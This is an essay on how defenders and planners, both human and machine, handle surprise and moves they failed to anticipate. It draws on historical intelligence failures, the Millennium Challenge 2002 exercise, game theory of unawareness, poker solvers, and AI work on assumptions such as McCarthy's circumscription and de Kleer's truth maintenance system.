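An American intelligence estimate of 19 September 1962 considered whether the Soviet Union would put ballistic missiles in Cuba and judged that this would break with all Soviet practice. Refugees and agents had been reporting missiles, but refugees had also reported them before there were any. Photographs could have settled the matter, but Brenner says that the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected the truth since August because the Soviets were installing anti-aircraft missiles, which he thought must be there to protect something important. His reasoning is a good example of a person using abduction, but his own analysts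 did not accept it.

Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence held that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not attack alone. By early October both armies were massing troops, and the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families home. The analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as fear of an Israeli attack. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, found the same habit in a collection of 25 poor decisions. Most came from inexperience, but in some the person had all the information and explained away each clue in turn. The Israeli assumption had been reasonable, but it failed because Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had settled for a smaller war. His army would seize a strip of land on the far side of the Suez Canal and hold it under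 the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles.

Before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israel's military believed that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting. It guarded the border with a fence, cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns, which let it keep fewer soldiers there. According to *The New York Times*, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan more than a year before the attack that described a mass assault, with drones to knock out the cameras and guns. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. During the attack, drones disabled communication towers and remote weapons much as the plan described, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people. An Israeli military inquiry published in 2025 found that the planners' worst case was a ground attack through up to eight points,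 but Hamas used more than 60 routes.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that failures like these are inevitable, because warnings are ambiguous and every remedy has drawbacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack comes in one month out of 200, and that a certain warning sign appears before nine attacks in ten but also in one quiet month out of 20. When the sign appears, the chance of an attack is still only about 8 percent. An analyst who always dismisses the sign will be right 11 times out of 12, and will probably earn a reputation for steadiness. Something similar happened in Israel in the spring of 1973, when the army prepared at considerable expense for an Egyptian attack that the intelligence chief correctly said was not coming. That success encouraged the wrong conclusion in October, when Egypt did attack.

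Daring attacks are particularly hard to judge. Brenner cites a paradox, named after the scholar Michael Handel, in which a very risky attack becomes less risky because the defender thinks it so unlikely.

None of the four attacks was strictly unanticipated, because someone on the defending side had described each one in some form. The defenders thought the attack unlikely or expected a smaller one. In 1973, Israeli planners had considered an Egyptian attack, but had hardly considered the limited war that Sadat had in mind. These cases are therefore evidence that people misjudge moves they have already thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how often people think of new ones.

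Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, an exercise that may help with both problems. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. People tend to find more faults when they take the failure as certain, and a junior officer can raise a doubt without seeming disloyal. But a commander still has to take the answers seriously, and the Israeli colonel had a better warning than most premortems would produce.

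### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case of a human commander outwitting an information-rich opponent comes from Millennium Challenge 2002, a U.S. military exercise. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 American service members took part at 25 locations, some in live manoeuvres and others in simulations. The National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. The American side, Blue, was testing a style of fast warfare that relied on superior information, including a database about the enemy that served as its opponent model. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, an imaginary adversary in the Persian Gulf.

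The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's account only in 2024. Van Riper (2002) writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that Blue sent demands that would expire on 27 July and rebuffed his two attempts to negotiate. He knew Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent the most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio. On 26 July he rehearsed a strike with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. The next day, after a second group of amphibious ships had entered the Gulf, he attacked first, with missiles from land, sea and air timed to arrive together.

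A retired naval officer assessed the damage and concluded that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The organisers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says the organisers based that number on how many ships Blue needed to carry on. A modelling error, discovered later, had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, his count fell by one cruiser.

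The organisers restricted Red further as the exercise went on. They had already barred it from starting major attacks at night, and now changed the night rules twice in two days. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to Red's forces. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and it could not use its chemical weapons. When Blue lacked the strength to take four defended islands, the organisers scripted a surrender on two of them. Van Riper concluded that Millennium Challenge had been a training exercise at most, and that nobody could use the result to support Blue's methods.

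Before the exercise ended, its commander, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that "this is free play", according to The Spokesman-Review. In its own review, his command later conceded that the organisers had constrained Red to the point that the ending was scripted and a Blue victory guaranteed. Other officers defended the decision. One, quoted anonymously in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said that both sides had faced constraints and that "you can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever". The exercise also had to test 51 initiatives, and thousands of troops were waiting to train. That was a fair reason to refloat the ships, but not to count what followed as a Blue success.

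The popular version of the story also needs some correction. Van Riper reports that the swarms of small boats writers often credit had minimal effects. He complains that the organisers let Blue's fleet into the Gulf unopposed before play began, but that decision also put the fleet within range of his missiles. The strike was planned and rehearsed, with little improvisation.

Blue had some warning. On 15 July, its analysts had noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from several directions at once. The database also described Red's use of couriers. Yet to Van Riper, Blue seemed to rely throughout on its usual technical countermeasures. If he is right, Blue had an accurate entry in its opponent model but made little use of it. The organisers made a similar mistake. Their intelligence cell believed Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once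 its main network was gone, and dropped this idea only after detailed briefings on Van Riper's methods.

Millennium Challenge is decent evidence that a capable person can find a gap in an opponent's plan, though the evidence comes from only one game and mostly from that person's own account. It offers almost no evidence about how people recover from a surprise, because the organisers gave Blue its ships back.

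### Recovering under fire

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is more useful for studying recovery. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, the true surprise came a few hours after the war began. Israel's air force had dominated the previous war, and its army relied on aircraft for much of what other armies do with artillery. Now Egyptian anti-aircraft missiles drove the aircraft away. Israeli tank crews counterattacked expecting to fight other tanks, but they met infantry with guided anti-tank missiles, which they had no way to counter, and suffered heavy losses.

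Israel had known that Egypt owned both weapons, but its planners had failed to imagine what Egypt could do by combining them. Once they saw it in the fighting, the Israelis adapted within days. Tank crews changed how they moved, and commanders broke up all-tank units and grouped the tanks with other arms that could deal with infantry. Staffs worked out how to fight with less air support, and units passed on whatever worked. On the night of 15 October, Israeli troops began crossing the canal themselves, and by the end of the war they had encircled an Egyptian army.

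This recovery from a failed assumption suggests that people may be better at recovering than at anticipating. Feedback is quick once fighting starts, which partly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But the recovery took thousands of people many days, with heavy loss of life, and owed little to any one commander's quick judgement. Egypt also helped by sending its tanks forward on 14 October, beyond most of their missile cover. A force that loses more in its first hours, or faces a more careful enemy, may have no time to learn.

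The Modern War Institute article recommends practising for failed assumptions. At the U.S. Army's staff college, officers played a board game of the Waterloo campaign in which, halfway through, the French side received hot-air balloons that could carry infantry over the enemy's lines. Their opponents then had to cope with a move that the rules had not included when they made their plans.

### Which commanders does history remember?

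Military history is full of commanders who broke the rules and won. Some probably had a special talent, but luck alone would also produce heroes. If 1,000 commanders each fought five battles with a 50 percent chance of winning each one, about 31 would win all five. Historians would write books about those 31 and find reasons for each victory, while the others would be much less famous. Kahneman and Klein make the same point about business leaders celebrated for their gut feelings, many of whom were mostly lucky. To measure the talent, a historian would have to start from every commander whose assumptions failed, including those who improvised and lost.

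The record of intelligence failures is selective in the opposite direction. Surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor are well known, but when a defender reads the signs correctly and reinforces a border, the enemy may call off the attack, leaving historians with no battle to study. People are probably better at anticipating attacks than the four failures suggest, but nobody can say by how much.

Japanese officers planned the raid on Pearl Harbor and American officers failed to expect it, so the raid is evidence of both human imagination and its limits. An attacker needs to find only one weakness and can spend months preparing to exploit it, while a defender has to consider every attack that might matter and decide which ones to commit scarce troops against. Van Riper's success as an attacker therefore doesn't show that he would have anticipated his own strike if he had commanded Blue.

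## Can a planner protect itself against a move it has not listed?

Defenders who cannot tell where an attack will come can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, to choose a plan without predicting what the attacker will do. The plan protects them only against moves included in the model, and researchers have tried several ways to extend that protection.

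### A guarantee without a prediction

Suppose a defender has enough troops to guard a bridge or a ford, but not both, and an attacker will cross at one of them. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that the defender stops the attack.

| | Attack at the bridge | Attack at the ford |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard the bridge** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Guard the ford** | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A defender who always guards the bridge can count on only 0.3, because an attacker who learns the habit will use the ford. Always guarding the ford is worse, at 0.1. Choosing at random does better than either. If p is the probability of guarding the bridge, the chance of stopping the attack is:

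- at the bridge, 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p
- at the ford, 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

Raising p increases the chance of stopping an attack at the bridge and reduces it at the ford, so the lower of the two chances is highest when they are equal. Setting 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.7 − 0.4p gives p = 0.5, which makes both chances 0.5. A defender who decides by a fair coin toss each night will therefore stop half of all attacks on average, whether they come at the bridge or the ford.

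The coin toss is the defender's equilibrium strategy. The attacker's is to attack the bridge one time in three, which limits the defender to 0.5 whichever crossing the troops guard. When both sides play these strategies, neither can gain by changing only its own. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that such a pair of strategies exists for every finite two-sided contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

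The defender needs no opponent model for this, because the attacker's doctrine, habits and intentions make no difference. The defender could even announce the coin toss, as long as the attacker does not learn the result. But the coin toss does not exploit a predictable enemy. If the attacker always goes for the bridge, a defender who knows this can stop 90 percent of attacks, while one who tosses a coin stops only 50 percent.

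### The crossing that was not on the list

Now suppose the attacker finds a path through a marsh, where troops posted at the bridge or the ford would stop a crossing only 5 percent of the time. The defender's guaranteed chance of stopping the attacker falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The calculation was correct, but the defender could not have seen this danger from it, because von Neumann's theorem covers only the moves listed in the table, and the marsh was not one of them.

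The defender could instead keep the troops in a central reserve, which stops a crossing anywhere with probability 0.4. If the game includes only the two listed attacks, the reserve looks worthless, because the coin toss stops either one with probability 0.5. A program searching for the best strategy would never choose the reserve, and a designer simplifying the model to save computing time might delete it.

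Let ε be the probability that the attacker makes an unlisted move like the marsh crossing. The chance of stopping the attack is then:

- with the coin toss, 0.5(1 − ε) + 0.05ε = 0.5 − 0.45ε
- with the reserve, 0.4(1 − ε) + 0.4ε = 0.4

The reserve is better when 0.4 > 0.5 − 0.45ε, or ε > 2/9, so the defender should hold the troops back if an unlisted move is more than about 22 percent likely. The five percent that the Boer officer might have assigned to "something else" would have been far too low to justify a reserve.

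A planner can use this hedge without having thought of the marsh, but must make three new assumptions. The first is the value of ε, which is a prediction about the enemy, and the equilibrium strategy was attractive mainly because it avoided such predictions. An attacker who knows about both the marsh and the coin toss will use the marsh every time, so ε is the probability that such a crossing exists and that the enemy has found it.

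The defender also has to assume that the reserve works against a move that nobody has described. If the reserve would stop an unlisted crossing only 10 percent of the time, the threshold for ε rises from 2/9 to 2/3. If the enemy lands behind the reserve, the reserve may be useless. The defender also has to guess how often the guards would stop an unlisted crossing. If they did so 20 percent of the time instead of 5, the threshold would be 1/3.

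These guesses are rough, but people can make some of them sensibly. An officer may have good reason to think that a mobile force in the middle would be useful against most surprises, even if the officer can't name a specific surprise. A program could calculate the threshold and leave the officer to judge whether ε is above it.

Including the marsh in the table is still much better than hedging against unlisted moves. The equilibrium strategy is then to hold the reserve every time, which guarantees 0.4 without requiring an estimate of ε.

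### How poker programs handle unlisted bets

Designers of poker programs have had to deal with unlisted moves. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, largely because a player may bet almost any amount. No computer can solve the whole game, so designers solve a smaller version with only a few bet sizes, but opponents can still bet other amounts.

For years, the leading programs used action translation, treating an unlisted bet as a similar listed one. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of responding to a bid of $150 as if it were $200. The program's response is then designed for a slightly different amount, and an opponent can choose the amounts for which that response is worst.

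Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, developed a way to calculate a new answer during play. This is difficult because, with hidden information, the best reply depends on what the opponent could have done instead. They illustrate this with a coin that only the first player sees. That player can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or make the second player guess how it landed, winning a dollar if the guess is wrong and losing a dollar if it is right. The second player should guess tails 75 percent of the time, because the first player then gains nothing by refusing to sell, however the coin landed. If the second player guessed tails less often, a first player holding tails would do better by refusing to sell, and if more often, one holding heads would. If the two selling prices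 are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75 percent of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged.

Brown and Sandholm's method, nested subgame solving, takes this into account:

1. The opponent makes a bet that is missing from the program's model.
2. The program builds a new, smaller game that starts just after that bet.
3. In this smaller game, the opponent may also decline to continue and take a payoff instead. The program sets that payoff at its estimate of what the opponent could have earned with listed bets.
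4. The program solves the smaller game, plays the result, and starts again if another unlisted bet arrives.

The aim is that the opponent gains nothing by having chosen an unlisted bet.

Brown and Sandholm tested this on a simplified form of poker with bets of half the pot, three-quarters of the pot and the full pot. They removed the three-quarters bet from one player's model and calculated how much a perfect opponent could win from that player. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. With action translation, the player could lose 1,465 units per hand more than with perfect play. The best version of nested solving cut this to 119. A player who folded every hand would lose at most 1,000, so a player using action translation could do worse than that because of a single missing bet size halfway between two listed ones.

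In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onwards against four leading poker specialists. It won by an average of 147 units per hand over 120,000 hands. The specialists could bet any amount, but they did not find a weakness large enough to win. The match doesn't show how much of Libratus's margin came from handling unlisted bets.

This is good evidence that a machine can cope with a move its planning model left out. But the designers had left the bet out to save computing time, and the program still had the full rules of poker, which define what every bet does to the pot and what can happen next. A military planner could do something similar if its simulation allowed forces to cross the marsh and its designers had only left the crossing off the list of options. If the simulation treats the marsh as impassable, the planner cannot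 build a smaller game in which the enemy crosses it.

Poker is also easier than combat in other ways. Players announce every bet, whereas the raiders who went after the Boers' horses gave no warning. A poker player can still choose any reply after an unexpected bet, but troops at the bridge may be too far from the marsh for any recalculation to help. Brown and Sandholm also gave up a strict guarantee to use estimates, which are good only if the listed moves include some that are nearly as strong for the opponent as the missing one. A few bet sizes usually meet this condition, but a list that omits the marsh does not, because crossing there raises the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 95 percent.

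### Planning supply routes against an attacker

In *Contested Route Planning* (2025), Černý, Iyengar and Kroer worked with the U.S. Office of Naval Research to apply equilibrium strategies to military supply. In their model, Blue drives a vehicle across a real road map while Red chooses stretches of road to attack, within a fixed budget. Blue tries to minimise a combination of travel time and danger, and Red tries to maximise it. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the vehicle on a bridge and a 20% chance on an ordinary road.

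A map allows far too many routes to list, so the program builds its list as it goes. It starts with a few routes and a few attack plans, and finds the equilibrium strategies for that small game. Then it searches the whole map for the route that does best against Red's current strategy, and searches for the attack plan that does best against Blue's. It adds both to the game and solves it again, repeating these steps until neither search finds a worthwhile improvement. Černý and colleagues report that this takes from seconds to a few minutes.

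Like other search programs, this one can find enemy moves that nobody entered, but only those that the map, the budget and the rules allow.

In one scenario, Blue drives a vehicle between two bases in southern California. If Blue always takes the fastest route and Red can make five attacks on its bridges, the vehicle gets through only 3 percent of the time. Choosing routes at random according to the equilibrium strategy raises this to about 70 percent.

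Černý and colleagues also tested what happens when Blue is wrong about Red's budget. A Red with a larger budget than Blue assumed can combine attacks in ways that Blue's model didn't include, so this is a mild test of unlisted moves. The table shows the chance of getting through on the same drive for some of these tests.

| Budget that Blue planned for | Real budget 1 | Real budget 2 | Real budget 5 |
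|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| **2** | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| **5** | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Planning for a budget of 2 when the real budget is 1 lowers Blue's success rate by 7 percentage points, while planning for 1 when the real budget is 2 lowers it by 33. Slightly overestimating the enemy is therefore much safer here than underestimating it. But assuming the worst can also do harm. A plan made for a budget of 6 achieves only 0.57 against a budget of 3, compared with 0.85 for the correct plan. Small differences mean little because the figures are uneven. This may be partly because Blue's strategy minimises time and danger together rather than the chance of being stopped.

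The harm from underestimating Red depends on the roads. On a supply run in eastern Ukraine, a plan that assumes Red has a budget of 1 succeeds 42 percent of the time when the budget is actually 6, compared with 71 percent for a plan that assumes 6. On a longer Californian route with unavoidable bottlenecks, the figures are 26 and 29 percent, so knowing Red's budget hardly helps.

All of these results come from computer experiments on map data, in which Red surprises the planner only by doing more of what the planner already expects. Nobody tested a Red that does something different in kind, such as following the vehicle or bribing the driver.

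### When the two sides are playing different games

The defender and the attacker at the river have different lists of what can happen, rather than different estimates of the odds of a marsh crossing. Hypergame theory, which the operational researcher Peter Bennett helped to develop in the late 1970s, describes conflicts of this kind. As *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) explains, a hypergame consists of a set of players and, for each one, a perceptual game, which is the conflict as that player understands it. Bennett called the result of a mismatch between these games strategic surprise, and he and Malcolm Dando used the method to study the fall of France in 1940.

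What each side knows about the other's game also matters. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) distinguishes three levels of this knowledge, which the river crossing can illustrate.

At level zero, both sides see all three crossings. The defender holds the reserve, and the attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time.

At level one, the defender has not thought of the marsh, and the attacker does not realise this. The attacker therefore expects to meet the reserve and sees no advantage in one crossing over another. In equilibrium, the attacker could use the marsh as rarely as two times in nine, just enough to stop a fully informed defender from going back to the coin toss.

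At level two, the attacker has worked out that the marsh is missing from the defender's list, so it always goes that way and succeeds 95 percent of the time. Much of the value of a surprise therefore comes from knowing that the other side has not thought of it.

A mistaken view can also last a long time. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that if both sides do what the other expects, neither has a reason to revise its view, even if both views are wrong. A level-one attacker who keeps choosing the bridge and the ford will lead the defender to believe that those are the only crossings. Years of accurate forecasts are therefore poor evidence that the defender's list is complete.

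Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, worked out a more detailed theory with numerical payoffs. One of their examples has two players, here called Ann and Bob. Ann can stop the game, which gives each of them 1, or pass the decision to Bob. He can then choose between an outcome that gives Ann 2 and himself 3, and one that gives Ann nothing and himself 2. Ann should pass, because Bob will choose the first outcome, which is better for both. If she doesn't know he has that option, she will stop, and both will get less.

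Ann may stop even if she knows about Bob's better option. If she thinks there is a probability p that Bob has overlooked it, passing is worth 2(1 − p) to her, so she should stop when p is more than one half. Similarly, a commander with a complete list of moves may still misjudge whether an enemy has noticed an opportunity.

Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a collection of games. One is the game as an all-knowing modeller would describe it, and the others are the games that players believe they are in, or believe that other players believe they are in. Halpern and Rêgo define a generalised equilibrium, in which every player does as well as possible in the game that player believes is real, and prove that one always exists. At the river, the coin toss would be part of such an equilibrium, so the defender would play perfectly in the game it believes it is in and still lose 95 percent of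 the time.

### What can the player inside the game work out?

The modeller's game includes the marsh, so whoever writes the game down has already thought of it. Historians can write such a game after a war, and attackers can write one before a war if they know what the defender has missed. Defenders cannot write one for moves they have missed themselves, because writing down a missing move would put it on their list.

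In ordinary game theory, a strategy is a plan that says what the player will do in every situation that can arise. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, show that a player who is unaware of some moves cannot make such a plan, because the player cannot plan for situations they cannot imagine. Their model includes a strategy for what the player would do after learning of a new move, but only the modeller can see it. Halpern and Rêgo treat a person before and after such a discovery as two separate players, since the first could not have prepared anything for the second.

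Heifetz and colleagues also show why assigning zero probability to a move differs from not having thought of it. Suppose a commander must choose between a policy suited to a normal situation and one suited to an emergency. An expert who wants the same result as the commander, and would lose a great deal by lying, recommends the emergency policy.

A commander who had considered the emergency but ruled it out can make sense of the expert's recommendation by reasoning that the expert would not lie, so the emergency must be real. A commander who has never thought of such an emergency has no explanation, concludes that the expert is behaving irrationally and keeps the normal policy. This commander might instead invent an explanation, but it could easily be wrong, such as that the expert has turned against the commander. A good warning can therefore fail through no fault of the expert. The commander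 needs to be told what the emergency is as well as what to do.

Players can still suspect that their list is incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a virtual move, an entry for an unspecified move the other side might make. The player estimates how the game would go afterwards, much as a chess program stops looking ahead and scores the position. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that an army which suspects its enemy of having an unknown technology might become more willing to make peace. The reserve at the river is a hedge against a virtual move, where ε is the probability of the move and 0.05 and 0.4 are the scores. The defender can use the theory to apply these numbers consistently, but not to obtain them.

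A suspicion can also be a reason to investigate. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, a professor suggests a book to a doctoral student who needs a dissertation topic. The student decides to read it, expecting to learn something without knowing what. The book contains one topic much better than any the student had considered and one that is worse. A commander might likewise send a patrol along the whole river, even though no listed enemy move calls for one.

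The economist George Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory eliminated "surprise, the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war", because it assumed that players knew every possibility. Schipper (2021) quotes this in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* and replies that the newer theory of games with unawareness can represent surprise. He distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds new ones.

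In Schipper's first example, a manager delegates a job to an employee, thinking the employee can do only two things. The employee does a third, which gives the manager nothing. Next time, the manager knows about that action and does the job herself. Schipper calls the original game "self-destroying" because playing it sensibly changes how a player sees it. He proves that if the same people keep playing, the discoveries must eventually stop, since nobody forgets a move and there are only finitely many to find. But they can stop before everyone has found every move, if the way people now play reveals nothing new.

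An army may not get that far. Schipper's players meet repeatedly, but a defender who learns about the marsh by losing the river may not get another chance to use that knowledge. Schipper also assumes that players understand what a new move is worth to them as soon as they have seen it. He admits that this isn't always realistic, and gives the example of Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without immediately realising that they were harmful.

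Schipper has answered Shackle's complaint from the modeller's point of view, but the modeller supplies the new moves, and no theorem here explains how a player inside the game would think of one. This is true whether the player is a general or a program, so these results give no reason to think that people are better at thinking of new moves. They do show that neither can rely only on calculating harder within a given list.

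### Revising beliefs after a discovery

Bayes' rule cannot add a new possibility, so a planner who has just thought of one needs another way to include it. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same when a new one appears.

The Boer officer in the earlier example gave 40 percent to an undefended crossing, 30 to the enclosure or the trench, 20 to the village and 10 to the riverbed. Suppose he then thinks of a raid on the horses and gives it 20 percent. The other four possibilities now share the remaining 80 percent in their old proportions, which makes them 32, 24, 16 and 8. An undefended crossing is still twice as likely as a garrison in the village. The rule does not determine the raid's probability, so the officer has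 to choose it himself.

The rule is sensible if the idea simply occurs to him, but less so if he gets it from fresh tracks leading into the river. The tracks are also evidence that makes it less likely the British are in the village, so the old proportions should change. *Unforeseen Evidence* handles this in two steps, first making room for the new possibility and then updating on the evidence in the ordinary way.

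The 2013 rule also applies only after a discovery. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that this rule left out beliefs about becoming aware of something new, which Karni and Vierø added in 2017. A planner needs such beliefs to estimate ε in advance.

War adds a further difficulty, because the enemy may have arranged for the planner to discover the new possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises this objection for contracts, where one party can choose whether to tell the other about a possibility. In its solution, the newly informed party asks why the other side would have revealed the possibility, then keeps the old proportions only among the possibilities it still cannot rule out.

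At the river, the attacker could lay planks at the edge of an impassable marsh and let the defender's scouts find them. A defender who believes there is a path will give up the coin toss for the reserve, which lowers the chance of stopping an attack at the bridge or the ford from 0.5 to 0.4. But if the path is real and the defender ignores it, the chance of stopping the attack falls to 0.05. The defender should therefore switch to the reserve if the path is more than 2/9 likely to be real. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to one particular marsh, which a patrol can inspect.

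## Can a machine represent the assumptions its plan rests on?

The defender at the river can send a patrol to check the marsh only because somebody has put the assumption "nobody can cross the marsh" into words. Some of a machine planner's assumptions are also stated explicitly. If an officer enters that a bridge will carry 60 tonnes, the program can look up that entry, plan without it and compare the results.

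Programmers also build in assumptions when they choose what a program will keep track of. If it records each bridge only as open or closed, it treats every open bridge as usable by any vehicle. An officer who reads through the entries won't find this assumption, because nobody typed it in. A scout who finds a bridge that carries trucks but not tanks has no way to record that.

Assumptions that come from training are harder to find. If opponents seldom abandoned a crossing during self-play, the resulting policy may act as though they never do, even though no single parameter represents that assumption. Developers can expose it by running the policy against a simulated opponent that abandons the crossing, but they have to think of that test first.

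### The bridge that nobody mentioned

A programmer cannot write down every assumption a plan rests on, because there is always another condition to add. Suppose a program contains the rule that a column can cross a river wherever there is a bridge. The rule fails if a span has collapsed, so the programmer adds that the bridge must be standing. The bridge must also bear the column's weight, and its deck must be above the floodwater. The approaches must be clear of mines and refugees, the enemy's guns must be out of range, and the drivers must be awake. The computer scientist John McCarthy named this difficulty the qualification problem in the 1970s.

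McCarthy uses an old puzzle as his example in *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A programmer can describe any position by counting the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The goal is to get from 3, 3, 1 to 0, 0, 0. There are only 32 combinations, so a program can easily find a solution that takes 11 crossings.

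McCarthy then imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. When the puzzler excludes bridges, this person proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. On hearing the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and later that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce. In a war he would be a dangerous opponent, because an enemy has good reason to look for options that the other side's description leaves out.

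The three numbers cannot represent a bridge or a leak, so a program that works with them cannot discover either. McCarthy wanted to know how a sensible reader gets from the English puzzle to those numbers, since the reader cannot deduce that there is no bridge. His proposed answer was circumscription, a formal way of conjecturing that the only relevant things are those whose existence follows from the known facts. The program's rule becomes "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it". If no known fact implies an obstacle, the program provisionally concludes that there is none.

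This step isn't possible in ordinary logic, where whatever follows from a set of facts still follows after someone adds more facts. With circumscription, the news that the boat leaks cancels the earlier conclusion that it can cross.

A military planner can replace the endless list with one explicit entry, "nothing prevents the column from using the bridge", which an officer can see and question. But like the Boer officer's "something else", the entry doesn't specify what to look for.

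McCarthy writes in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that a program might carry out a plan based on such conjectures at once, or might first look for further facts that would change the plan. Everyone accepts that a puzzle has no hidden bridges, but someone standing beside a real river should treat their absence as a hypothesis.

Some of McCarthy's critics suggested giving the bridge a low probability instead. He replied that people settle on the normal picture, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider such possibilities, so they have no probability to assign. Game theorists would call this unawareness. McCarthy wanted machines to imitate people in this, since a planner that stopped to consider every such possibility would never finish a plan. But ignoring these possibilities also leaves a planner open to unanticipated moves, whether it is a person or a program built on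 McCarthy's lines.

### Tracing a conclusion back to its assumptions

Once someone has stated an assumption, a program can reliably track what depends on it. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a way to do this using a truth maintenance system (TMS), a component that records a program's reasoning. The program's problem solver draws conclusions and reports the reason for each one. The TMS then labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are sufficient to support it.

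Suppose a relief column has to reach a surrounded garrison by dawn. The plan has three stated assumptions:

- **Bridge:** the bridge will carry the column.
- **Ford:** the ford is shallow enough for trucks, though not firm enough for tanks.
- **Garrison:** the garrison can hold out until dawn.

The trucks can cross if either the bridge or the ford assumption is true, so the label for "trucks cross" contains two separate sets. The trucks relieve the garrison only if they cross and the garrison is still holding, so each set in the label for relieving the garrison contains two assumptions. The table shows how the labels change as news arrives.

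| Conclusion | At first | Enemy destroys the bridge | Ford and garrison assumptions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks cross the river | {bridge} or {ford} | {ford} | {ford} |
| Tanks cross the river | {bridge} | no support | no support |
| Garrison holds until dawn | {garrison} | {garrison} | {garrison} |
| Trucks relieve the garrison | {bridge, garrison} or {ford, garrison} | {ford, garrison} | no support |

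When scouts report that the enemy has blown up the bridge, the program deletes every set that contains the bridge assumption. The tanks can no longer cross, but the trucks can still use the ford, so the relief can go ahead without anyone working out the whole plan again.

Then an officer points out that the garrison can hold until dawn only if heavy rain slows the attackers, and that heavy rain would flood the ford. The ford could still be passable, or the garrison could still hold until dawn, but not both. De Kleer calls such a combination of assumptions a nogood. The program keeps the conclusions that depend on only one of them and drops the conclusion that the garrison can be relieved, which depends on both.

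De Kleer designed this system to replace ones that could work with only one consistent set of assumptions at a time. When two assumptions clashed, those systems had to give up one of them, which made it difficult to compare two solutions. His system can keep incompatible plans side by side, which is useful to a staff considering several courses of action. It also saves work by not examining every combination of assumptions. The number of combinations grows from eight with three assumptions to more than a billion with 30. To find out whether a conclusion holds under a given combination, the program checks whether that combination contains one of the sets in the conclusion's label.

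The labels are complete only with respect to what the problem solver has supplied. The truth maintenance system treats "the ford is shallow enough for trucks" as a symbol and does not interpret its meaning. If nobody has entered the assumption that the enemy will not shell the ford, that assumption appears in no label, and the relief appears to require only {ford, garrison}.

The method works best on problems like one of De Kleer's own examples, finding faults in electronic circuits. He describes an earlier program whose assumptions were that each component worked properly. When its predictions contradicted a measurement, one of the assumptions behind them had to be false, and the program could suggest which measurement to take next. An engineer can use the circuit diagram to list nearly everything that might fail, but a military staff has no such diagram of a war.

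### How planners look for assumptions that matter

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning, a method for human planners. Planners search an existing plan for its assumptions, including unstated ones. They concentrate on assumptions that could plausibly fail while the plan is in use and that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change substantially if they failed. For each of these, they look for signposts, early signs that the assumption is weakening. They also choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

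In the relief plan, a signpost for the assumption about the garrison might be an hourly report of the garrison's remaining ammunition. Dropping more ammunition by parachute would be a shaping action, and preparing aircraft to evacuate the garrison would be a hedging action.

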